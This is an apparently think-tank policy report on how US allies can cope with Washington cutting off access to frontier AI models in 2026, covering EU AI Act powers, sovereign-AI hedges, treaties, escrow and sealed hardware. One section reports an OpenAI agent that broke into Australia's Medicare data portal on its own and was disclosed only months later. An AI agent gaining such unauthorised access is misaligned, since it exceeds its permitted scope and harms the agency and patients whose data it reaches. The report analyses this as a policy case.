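The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that Britain lacks. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to provide documents and information about a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

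RUSI contrasts the Commission's published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. A company can read in the articles what the Commission may ask for, and it can challenge a demand in court.

But the articles are better suited to an investigation than to a quick test before launch. The Commission has to give reasons and set a deadline, and the AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model. The company may have released a newer version before the evaluation ends. UK AISI, which had no legal power to test GPT-6 Astra, tested it before its release in September 2026. That month ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's older Mythos 5 after months of talks, according to The Next Web.

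The Act also applies to models on the EU market. Because Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it could have argued that the Commission had no authority over the model. The AI Office might have replied that it was entitled to examine the underlying model because the publicly available Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards.

If Washington forbade a company to share a model with foreigners, the threat of a European fine would be unlikely to persuade the company to share it. The company could withdraw the model from Europe, in which case the Commission would lose its legal claim and everyone there would lose access.

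### Who should have warned Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI appears to have discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, though both dates are less certain than the June date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident later in September. Business Standard called it one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency on its own.

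On this timeline, OpenAI took one to three months to notice what its agent had done, then another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. It may have needed some of those days to work out which files the agent had reached, because an inaccurate warning can send a government looking in the wrong place. But it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

It is hard to find a rule that clearly required OpenAI or the US government to warn Australia sooner. One possible starting point is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court thought Albania must have known about the mines. Lawyers still disagree about how far this duty to warn extends to computer networks. The US government also could have passed on a warning only if it knew about the breach.

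American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people, including foreigners, when they learn of a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. This duty clearly does not cover a break-in at a health portal. A convention adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, sets a broader rule for nuclear accidents, requiring governments to notify any country the radiation might reach. No comparable treaty covers AI incidents.

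Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The rule might have covered a similar break-in at a French portal, depending on how much harm the agent had done. It gives Australia no right to a warning, although the AI Office could choose to send one.

A duty to warn should start with the company, because it has the agent's records and will often know of an incident before any government does. But the company may hesitate, because a warning could bring lawsuits, bad publicity or a demand to switch the model off. A government that learns of the incident next may also delay, so that it can fix the same weakness in its own systems before telling anyone else.

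On 9 October 2026, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If those reports go only to Washington, the US government may know about a break-in at an allied ministry before the ministry does. The ally would then depend on American officials to warn it, and the September request suggests that those officials may want to secure American systems first.

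## How partners reduce their dependence on American AI

An ally that fears losing American AI can sign a backup contract with another company within weeks. At the other extreme, it can join several countries in training their own model, which would take years and probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Most of the plans governments cited after the June 2026 directive predated it, and many had less funding than the headlines suggested.

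### Five hedges and what they cover

| Hedge | Cut-off it covers | Main remaining weakness | Distance behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | An order or failure affecting one company | An order covering all American companies | Little or none |
| Open-weight model run locally | Any remote shutdown | The developer may stop publishing new versions | Months |
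| Domestic computing capacity | Loss of foreign data centres | Imported chips, and no control over foreign models | Depends on the model |
| National frontier model | Loss of foreign models, including future ones | Cost, shortage of talent, imported chips | Probably large for a mid-sized country |
| Joint model | The same | Partners may fall out | Unknown |

The June order named only Anthropic's models, so a customer that also had a contract with OpenAI could keep working. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary published a week after the shutdown, argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable 5. Setting up a fallback mostly takes staff time, because someone has to test the second model and adapt the software built around the first. A fallback also protects against a supplier's financial collapse, which Woodward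 and Rogoyski treat as a real risk in their University of Surrey paper because some AI laboratories depend on huge amounts of investment.

A backup supplier that is also American gives weak protection against US government restrictions, though. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 too. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, the security executive Alex Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. Demand continued after access returned, when Fortune (2026) argued that customers still needed fallbacks for anything essential.

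A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is safe from a remote shutdown. The weights are often free, but the ministry has to pay for chips, electricity and staff to keep the system secure. It also has to accept a model that is less capable than the best American ones. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In June, AI Frontiers likewise described open models as "only months behind".

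Whether a few months matter depends on the task. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. In AI Frontiers' view, most European work did not need the best model, apart from some cyber defence.

Even a short lag can be serious in cyber defence. GPT-6 Astra broke into UK AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release only eight weeks earlier, could not. A defender using a seven-month-old model could face attackers with abilities that its own model lacks.

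Partners that rely on Chinese models also depend on companies that answer to Beijing. Those companies could stop publishing new versions, and testers would struggle to rule out hidden faults in the existing ones.

Domestic data centres protect a country if foreign cloud companies refuse to serve it. A country also needs them to run open-weight models on a large scale or to train its own. They give much less protection to users of American models. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, warns that hosting American services on French soil would not stop Washington from having them switched off.

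The council thinks local hosting could help France in negotiations, and AI Frontiers gives this argument more weight. Anthropic was so short of computing power that by May it had agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. A company that depended on European data centres would have a strong reason to lobby against cutting Europe off. But Europe has to build them first, and energy is expensive. OpenAI cited British energy costs when it paused plans for a data centre in north-east England, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*.

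Only one of these hedges, training a national frontier model, would protect a single country against losing access to future models as well as current ones. The London company Cosine says it is building Britain's first such model, Lumen Sovereign. It plans to train the model entirely on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and have it ready for use by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026).

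The British government's Sovereign AI programme, which supplies the computing time, offers each start-up up to 1 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Meta reported using about 31 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million for its much more efficient V3. Unless Cosine gets a larger allowance or finds a way to train with far less computing time, Lumen Sovereign is unlikely to match the best American models of 2026. It could still be useful to its intended customers because it should run on networks with no internet connection, which can't reach a model on an American server.

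Several countries could share the cost of a more ambitious project. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). AI Frontiers suggests following the example of the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that four European countries developed together. *Europe 2031*, a report by European researchers and investors, came out the day before the June shutdown. It argued that a coalition of middle-sized powers was the only plausible way to keep enough leverage, as Key recounts in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. The coalition's members would have to agree on who holds the model weights and what happens if a country leaves.

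A backup contract or a local open-weight model would have got most users through the 18 days in June. The expensive hedges protect against a long ban on all American models, which has never happened. In the threshold model, a government would pay for these hedges only if it thought such a ban was fairly likely or would be extremely damaging.

### Reactions to the June directive

Two days after the shutdown, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that countries would be wrong not to diversify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada’s Mark Carney says U.S. AI restrictions underscore risks of dependence* (2026). He compared the danger to the 2008 financial crisis, in which the failure of a few institutions spread to many others. He also said there was still "a good flow of information" with American officials, according to Erkul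 Dayanc's *Canadian premier warns AI export ban shows risks of reliance* (2026).

Later that week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition at the G7 summit, and Canada backed the idea, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). The proposal led to no binding agreement. Carney was looking for alternatives to American AI while keeping close ties with Washington.

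European parliamentarians were angrier. Renew Europe, the parliament's liberal group, issued a statement titled *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). In it, the Dutch member Bart Groothuis complained of an American "nobody but us" mentality and said Europe needed its own models or faced "digital colonization". His French colleague Christophe Grudler wanted to mobilise billions of euros for European AI. Aura Salla of Finland said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. But she also argued that Europe was better off without Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they were a cybersecurity risk.

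President Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort that weekend. In the remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes, he spoke of AI that was "reliable, open and safe" but did not give a budget.

Some observers thought the talk of a kill switch went too far. An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found no sign of a deliberate attempt to cut Europe off and argued that officials had probably used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. But users need a fallback even if the loss of access is accidental.

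### Plans, promises and money

| Plan | Announced in 2026 | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| British Sovereign AI programme | By April | £500 million of public money |
| EU technological sovereignty package | 3 June | A €422 billion investment target without confirmed financing |
| Lumen Sovereign | 8 June | Memoranda of understanding and public computing time |
| British AI hardware plan | By 9 June | £1.1 billion, including support for chip start-ups |
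| Extra French investment in AI | 16 June | €655 million through the state's France 2030 programme |
| French replacement for Palantir | 16 June | A chosen supplier but no published timetable |
| Call for £20 billion in British sovereign AI | 30 September | An open letter from technology executives |

The first four plans came before the directive of 12 June. By January 2026, more than 50 countries had nearly 130 initiatives in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls for itself, according to figures from the think tank CNAS cited by Lawfare. The June shutdown greatly strengthened the case for these programmes, which already existed.

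The EU's €422 billion is the least certain of the large sums. It includes €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large computing sites, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes these figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", or money the European Commission hopes to attract. Private investors would supply most of the data-centre money, according to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*.

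The Cloud and AI Development Act, one of the package's two proposed laws, would create four levels of protection for public-sector cloud services. The lowest would require suppliers to keep data in Europe, and the highest would require full European development and control. National governments would decide which level each task needs. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

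RUSI expects governments to argue over the price of European services and over whether the strictest level would deny their armed forces the best AI. It also notes that the Commission committed to joining Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on chips and AI, the same week it proposed the package.

In Britain, BT, BAE Systems and several large banks are among the companies that signed up to help design Lumen Sovereign. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* points out that they signed memoranda, not contracts, and that the Isambard-AI supercomputer runs on American chips. According to the International Trade Administration (2026), a US government agency, the British government describes sovereign AI as "about leverage, not control" and accepts that Britain has no technology industry without American companies.

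The clearest apparent response to the events of June came from France. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace data-analysis software from the American company Palantir with a system from the French company ChapsVision. He said France must not depend on partners "capable of turning off the tap" on access to AI, according to NDTV's *France Drops US Spy Software Palantir* (2026).

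But the DGSI had started looking for a replacement before it renewed Palantir's contract in December 2025. Lecornu's office said the selection was still unfinished then, according to Cryptoast's *Le français ChapsVision remplace Palantir pour nos services de renseignement* (2026). The contract runs until 2028, and the service will keep using Palantir until the French system is ready. It had adopted Palantir's software as a temporary measure after the 2015 terrorist attacks. France's experience shows that a government can take years to leave a supplier it wants to replace, even when the product is ordinary software rather than a frontier model.

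Germany's armed forces had already ruled out Palantir for a military cloud and AI project in April, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026).

### Galileo, Europe's answer to GPS

Europe has already built an expensive substitute for the American Global Positioning System (GPS), which worked well and was free to use. The US armed forces run GPS, and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. European governments worried that in a crisis Washington might degrade the signal again or cut it off, so they planned a civilian-run system, Galileo.

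In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to the defence ministers of EU countries in NATO to object to Galileo, the EU's planned satellite navigation system, because its signals would overlap with a new military signal for GPS. In a war, American forces might want to jam an enemy's use of Galileo, and they could not do so without also jamming their own GPS signal. EU transport ministers approved the project anyway in March 2002.

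The two sides settled the dispute in June 2004. The EU agreed to move its encrypted government signal away from the American military one, so that each side could jam the other's signal locally without losing its own. They also agreed on a common design for civilian signals, so that one receiver could easily use both systems. Galileo therefore protects Europe much better against a peacetime withdrawal of GPS than against American jamming on a battlefield.

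The system was late and went far over budget. The Commission had expected services to start in 2008 and construction to cost a little over €3 billion, with private companies paying about two-thirds. The partnership collapsed in 2007 because the companies would not accept the financial risk, which left taxpayers to pay. The first services began in December 2016, by which time estimates of the cost had reached about €10 billion.

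Galileo is nevertheless a technical success. It is at least as accurate as GPS for ordinary users, and most new phones use both. When a fault took Galileo offline for nearly a week in July 2019, phones continued to use GPS. The United States has also helped Galileo. In 2024 the American company SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites from Florida because the EU could no longer use Russian rockets and its own new rocket was late.

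The main problem with using Galileo as a model for AI is that it took 14 years to go from approval to service. A navigation signal from 2002 would still be useful in 2016, so Europe could catch up slowly. An AI model released in 2040 that only matched today's best would be worth very little. Members of a joint AI project would have to keep paying for new models indefinitely, and keep agreeing on who pays.

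Partners would also have to keep trusting each other. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and a British company built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the European Commission barred British companies from security-sensitive work on the Public Regulated Service, Galileo's encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. The Commission was applying rules on non-members that Britain had accepted as a member. The EU was prepared to discuss letting Britain use the signal, but Prime Minister Theresa May said British forces could not depend on a system whose security Britain could not check. She gave up on using the signal in late 2018.

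Britain then planned its own satellite navigation system and set aside £92 million for a study, but abandoned the plan in 2020 and was left relying on GPS for secure military navigation. A country that joins a coalition to reduce its dependence on one supplier can lose access when its relations with the coalition change, and it may have trouble recovering what it paid in.

### Satellites without American parts

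The United States put commercial satellites and their components under its arms-export rules in 1999, after investigations into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A European satellite with even one controlled American part then needed a US licence, and the US government would not normally allow a launch from China. The French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites that it described as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

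Thales Alenia Space had designed a line of satellites to avoid US export controls. In 2013 the US State Department reached a settlement with Aeroflex, an American electronics supplier, over exports of controlled components without the required licences. Some of those components had gone into the satellites, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line. The following year the US government moved most commercial satellites back to less restrictive export rules, partly because American manufacturers had complained for years of losing business.

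Removing American technology from AI would be harder than removing it from satellites. A satellite maker has to replace a limited list of parts, while a model trained in Europe generally depends on American chips from the start. Washington could let a country keep its existing model and still refuse it the chips to train the next one.

### Whether frontier sovereignty is worth the money

The Surrey paper calls direct competition with the United States and China "all but impossible" for a country like Britain. According to AI Frontiers, Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still could not match OpenAI or Anthropic. The £20 billion that British executives requested in September (Woollacott, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, 2026) is roughly a fifth of Meta's planned investment.

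Woodward and Rogoyski would start with cheaper steps. They want governments to include the loss of access to frontier AI in national risk registers and procurement terms, so that officials at least know where they are exposed. They also want more spending on ordinary security, because the AI-assisted attacks documented so far exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. They think fixing those weaknesses currently protects more infrastructure than spending the same money on training an advanced model.

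Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match American models. She told Nolan that closing a gap of a few percentage points might not be worth the cost, and recommended smaller models that need less electricity.

The French council thinks leaving model development to others would be risky. Europe would remain short of people with frontier experience, including people who can evaluate frontier models, and would have no alternative when a supplier withdrew a tool such as Mythos. AI Frontiers agrees that Europe will eventually need its own capability, but would combine it with closer ties to American companies.

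The critics are more convincing about competing directly, since no public commitment in Europe comes close to the money required. The council's point about people is harder to dismiss. A research team costs far less than a frontier model, and a country without one would find it difficult to judge other countries' models or to catch up if a long ban came.

### What hedging does to safety

A backup contract does little to increase competition over dangerous capabilities because it adds no new AI developer. A new national laboratory could increase that competition if it got near the frontier, since it would be under pressure to catch up and might shorten its testing. Some British politicians were already moving in this direction in June, when Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, responded to the shutdown by criticising Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Wachter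 warned that fear of being left behind mainly helps the companies developing the technology.

Governments may also find it hard to oversee a laboratory they fund. Britain's science and technology ministry is responsible for both UK AISI and the Sovereign AI programme that supports Cosine, so it would be embarrassed if Lumen Sovereign failed a safety test. For now the danger is modest, because a model well behind the frontier adds few new risks, but the danger would grow if the project succeeded.

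Open-weight models create a different problem, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use. Anthropic was able to detect a Chinese operation in 2025 because the attackers were using its service. The French council argues, however, that open models let independent researchers examine systems that companies would otherwise keep closed.

A second source of AI models could make allies more willing to report problems. If Britain could manage without an American model for a few weeks, a British tester who found a serious flaw in it would have less reason to keep the flaw from Washington. Britain would also be harder to coerce in a trade dispute. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. New Zealand's stronger intelligence agency contributed more to its partners, which suggests that reducing dependence need not weaken cooperation.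 But the German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cyber specialists survived the June restrictions, so they may have stayed candid even without good alternatives.

A fallback would also weaken a justified restriction. If Washington had been right that Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave available, and an ally had owned an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, switching off Fable 5 would have left much of the danger in place. The United States would have had to persuade the ally to restrict its own model, and in June it published no technical evidence that might have persuaded an ally.

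## Arrangements that make access harder to withdraw

A promise of access to an American AI model is worth little if Washington can withdraw it without harming itself. A backup model limits the damage from a cut-off but does nothing to prevent one. Allies can try to make a cut-off less likely by narrowing Washington's legal freedom to order it or by making it more harmful to the United States. They can also try to hold a working copy of the model that nobody in the United States can switch off.

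### Exemptions, treaties and promises

The AUKUS exemption is the strongest concession Britain and Australia have won on American arms-export controls. AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States, covers nuclear-powered submarines and joint work on AI, among other things. American companies normally need a State Department licence to send weapons, or technical knowledge about them, even to close allies. In December 2023 Congress told the administration to exempt Britain and Australia once it judged their export controls comparable to American ones. The State Department reached that judgment only in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

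The licence exemption applies only if the goods or data stay within America, Britain and Australia. American exporters must register with the State Department, and British and Australian recipients must pass checks to become "authorised users". Technologies on an exclusion list, including much missile technology, still need licences, though the department promises quicker decisions on them.

The Australian government expected the exemption to free more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed these licences. It also expected to stop issuing about 900 permits a year for its own exports to the other two countries. The real effect is hard to measure because licensing statistics don't cover trade that no longer needs a licence. Companies complained that the list of excluded technologies covered too much of what AUKUS was meant to share.

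The exemption survived a change of president and a Pentagon review of AUKUS in 2025. A later administration can't repeal the law behind it without Congress, but the State Department can temporarily suspend any part of its arms-export regulations for security or foreign policy reasons.

None of this would have helped in June 2026, because the Commerce Department, not the State Department, controls exports of commercial software. Commerce had dropped most of its own licence requirements for Britain and Australia in April 2024, but its letter to Anthropic created a new one. Even a British agency with a licence could have lost it, since Commerce's regulations let the department suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

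The US Commerce Department nearly gave allies a standing exception for model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export these weights to anywhere not under an American arms embargo, if they met security conditions. The rule also left 18 allies, including Britain and Australia, with almost no limits on advanced chips, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

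The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In November 2026 Commerce formally rescinded it, removing both the control on model weights and the exception for allies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Allies lost no access, because without the control they didn't need the exception. But Commerce can still control a model by writing to its developer, and allies would then have no standing exception.

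A treaty offers more protection than a regulation or a president's word, because it binds later administrations and usually requires notice before either side leaves. The 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain is still in force, while Roosevelt's wartime promise lapsed soon after he died. Presidents can still withdraw from treaties. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter gave Taiwan the one year's notice that its defence treaty required, and when members of Congress sued him, the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. A year's notice would give a ministry that depends on an AI model time to change suppliers.

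Treaties can take years to come into force. President George W. Bush signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, but the Senate didn't approve them until 2010, and they took effect in 2012 and 2013. Companies made little use of them, partly because of their long lists of exclusions. An AI treaty that took as long and named particular models would be obsolete before it took effect. A treaty would have to guarantee procedures for withdrawing access, such as a notice period, written reasons and continued access for government testers during a dispute.

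### The "trusted partners" scheme

Three days after the June shutdown, G7 leaders met at Evian in France. Over the opening dinner, some delegates discussed a quicker remedy with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreign users, according to three diplomatic sources quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

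One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. An exemption for Britain would have covered UK AISI, the hospitals and every small firm, but Washington would have had to trust Britain to police all of them. Individual companies are easier to vet, and easier to drop without a diplomatic row. If only companies had qualified, though, a British bank might have had the model while the British government did not.

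The White House did not commit to the "trusted partners" scheme, saying that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The leaders' closing statement asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, The Straits Times reported, and the scheme remained under discussion. President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress in the coming weeks, according to Japan Today.

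Lutnick's letter of 26 June soon used the phrase with another meaning. It allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*), but the partners on his list were American organisations. He lifted the controls four days later, so no one needed an exemption any more. No G7 agreement on access seems to have followed.

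Allies went back to negotiating with the companies. Anthropic had earlier said it would extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and Axios reported in July that it was still working on this with the administration. Australian agencies got Fable 5 back in July but not Mythos, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, after what Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) called months of wrangling over the type and scope of its access. In practice, these arrangements are a trusted-partner scheme for companies and agencies, with no published criteria and no way to appeal.

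### Making a cut-off expensive

A supplier that loses money or help when it cuts off an ally has a reason to keep its promise even if no law requires it. Macron made the commercial version of this argument at Evian, saying nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the shutdown showed that the strategy behind the government's American AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to its decision-makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* compared the resulting harm with the distrust that followed the Snowden disclosures.

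The order went ahead even though all of these costs were foreseeable on 12 June. The costs may have shortened it, but complaints from American users may also have contributed.

The order also hurt Washington, which its drafters may not have intended. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency was using the latest version of Mythos and was among those affected. Because the ban on foreigners also shut out Americans, allies had some accidental protection, which will shrink as identity checks improve. By 26 June the government was working from a list of approved organisations, which let it exclude allies with much less harm to American users. Allies therefore have an interest in being hard to separate from those users, for instance by sharing cyber-defence systems with American forces.

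Allies could also threaten to withhold things the American AI industry needs. Suppose Washington would gain 5 from cutting off access to a model and lose 2 in sales, so it goes ahead. If the Netherlands could add a loss of 4 by refusing to supply chipmaking machines, the cut-off would no longer be worthwhile. But if the Dutch would lose 6 by carrying out the threat and their access to the model is worth only 3, Washington may reasonably doubt that they would do it.

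ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gives the Netherlands a strong position in theory. Installed machines also need ASML's engineers and spare parts, so refusing to service them would do harm sooner than refusing to sell new ones. But most of the chips in American AI data centres come from Taiwan, so a refusal would hurt the manufacturer TSMC first. ASML also makes an essential part of the machines, the light source, in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking its export.

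Japan tried something similar against South Korea in 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. It tightened licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought mostly from Japanese companies. South Korea's factories kept running. In response to the restrictions, its government paid for domestic substitutes and announced that it would end an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan. Under heavy American pressure, it reversed that decision only hours before the agreement was due to lapse. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

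China had more success against the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals it refines in far larger quantities than any other country. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese-owned companies. So Washington responds to this kind of pressure. But China doesn't depend on American troops, intelligence or warnings of cyberattacks. Since then, Washington has also worked to buy its minerals elsewhere.

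Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Axios that no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. That understates how much American AI companies need Taiwan's chip factories, but his conclusion is probably right, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and is very unlikely to use those factories as leverage. An open threat by one European ally would be more likely to provoke restrictions than to prevent them.

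Allies have more influence when they offer their skill in testing AI than when they threaten to withhold it. Britain could hardly withhold Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, because anyone can download it. It could refuse to share test results, but then dangerous flaws would remain in models that British people use. If the institute keeps finding faults that developers missed, those developers have a reason to argue for British access in Washington. But the White House made its September request despite knowing how capable the institute was, so this inducement is fairly weak too.

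### Keeping a working copy

Washington may still be able to cut off an ally's access to a model that runs on the ally's territory. In ordinary local hosting, the developer or a cloud company copies the encrypted weights to a data centre in the ally's country and loads them onto the chips there. The ally's documents can then stay in the country, but the supplier still controls which accounts may use the model, and its staff in the United States can close them. Cloud companies already host American models in Europe this way, and it didn't preserve anyone's access in June. If the ally seized the data centre, it couldn't decrypt the files stored there.

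A model stays usable after a cut-off only if it can run without contacting its supplier. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on servers in the customer's own building with no internet connection. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency bought the disconnected version of Google's cloud for a training and analysis centre. A government with such a system could keep using the model it had on the day of a cut-off, but it would get no new versions or repairs to faulty safeguards, and it would eventually run out of spare parts.

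Britain can fire the American Trident missiles on its submarines without American permission, but it relies on the United States to maintain them. The Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that without American help the nuclear force would probably last months rather than years. For an AI user, several months would be much better than the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June.

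Developers worry that a customer with the servers in its basement could copy the weights. Sealed hardware, which engineers call confidential computing, is meant to prevent this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them.
2. When the server starts, its chips measure the software on it and sign a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's key system checks the report. If the software is an approved version, it releases a decryption key that only those chips can use.
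4. The chips decrypt the weights inside protected memory. The ally's staff can put questions to the model but can't read the weights or remove its safeguards.

Google uses Nvidia chips with this kind of protection for Gemini on customers' premises.

How much the ally gains depends on how long the key lasts. If the key expires every day, the supplier can cut the ally off within a day. If it lasts 180 days and the supplier renews it every 30, the ally never has less than 150 days left. The two governments could negotiate this minimum, giving the ally a notice period that the hardware enforces even if the supplier's government changes its mind. A permanent key would protect the ally best, but the supplier could never recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

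Sealed hardware is also vulnerable to physical attack. In October 2025 American academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to intercept data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the host has. A supplier would therefore want guards, cameras and inspections as well as encryption.

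Every additional site also gives thieves another place to try. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a network at 10 megabits a second would take a thief about nine days, so a developer can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the building. Anthropic announced limits of this kind for its own systems in 2025, though such limits don't stop an insider from carrying the model out on a drive.

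In an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits an encrypted copy of the model with a third party, which checks that it works. A contract lists the events that allow its release to the ally, such as bankruptcy or a government ban. Splitting the decryption key among, say, five holders and requiring any three of them to act would prevent a single holder from leaking the model or blocking its release. The developer also has to replace the deposit with each new version, or the ally will receive an old model.

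Software companies have used escrow for decades to reassure customers who fear that a supplier will go bankrupt. Microsoft went further in April 2025 by promising to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend its European services. It also promised to fight any government's suspension order in court, a pledge that RUSI describes as an attempt to reassure Brussels after that month's American tariffs. Neither promise has been tested, and both concern cloud services, not the weights of a frontier model.

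A government ban is the hardest event for escrow to cover. An American escrow agent would have to obey the same order as the developer. A Swiss agent might not have to, but the developer would first need to export the weights to Switzerland, which might require a licence, and no American company can safely promise to help customers get round a future American order. Escrow therefore protects allies well if a company fails, but it protects them against a government ban only if Washington agrees in advance to the deposit and release of the weights.

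| Arrangement | What the ally keeps after a cut-off | Main risk to the supplier | Used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hosting under the supplier's control | Its own data | Theft from another site | Widely |
| Disconnected copy in sealed hardware | The existing model, until the key expires or the equipment fails | The host breaks the seal | Sold commercially, but apparently untested by a government ban |
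| Escrow | A copy, if the agent can lawfully release it | A leak, or a disputed release | For ordinary software |
| Readable weights | The existing model, indefinitely | Copying and removal of safeguards | For open-weight models |

American developers have been more willing to give model weights to their own government than to allied ones. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. No leading American developer is known to have given an ally a readable copy of its best closed model.

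### What partners must promise

The US government will not agree to any of these arrangements if it thinks the ally will leak the model. The usual assurances are vetting, secure buildings and limits on onward sharing, all of which have drawbacks.

Australia changed its criminal law to qualify for the AUKUS exemption. Since 2024, passing certain controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit has been an offence, much as under the American deemed-export rule. The law makes exceptions for citizens of 25 friendly countries and for basic research, which Australian universities had feared it would obstruct. Australia can now receive American technology more easily, but it has less freedom to decide whom to work with.

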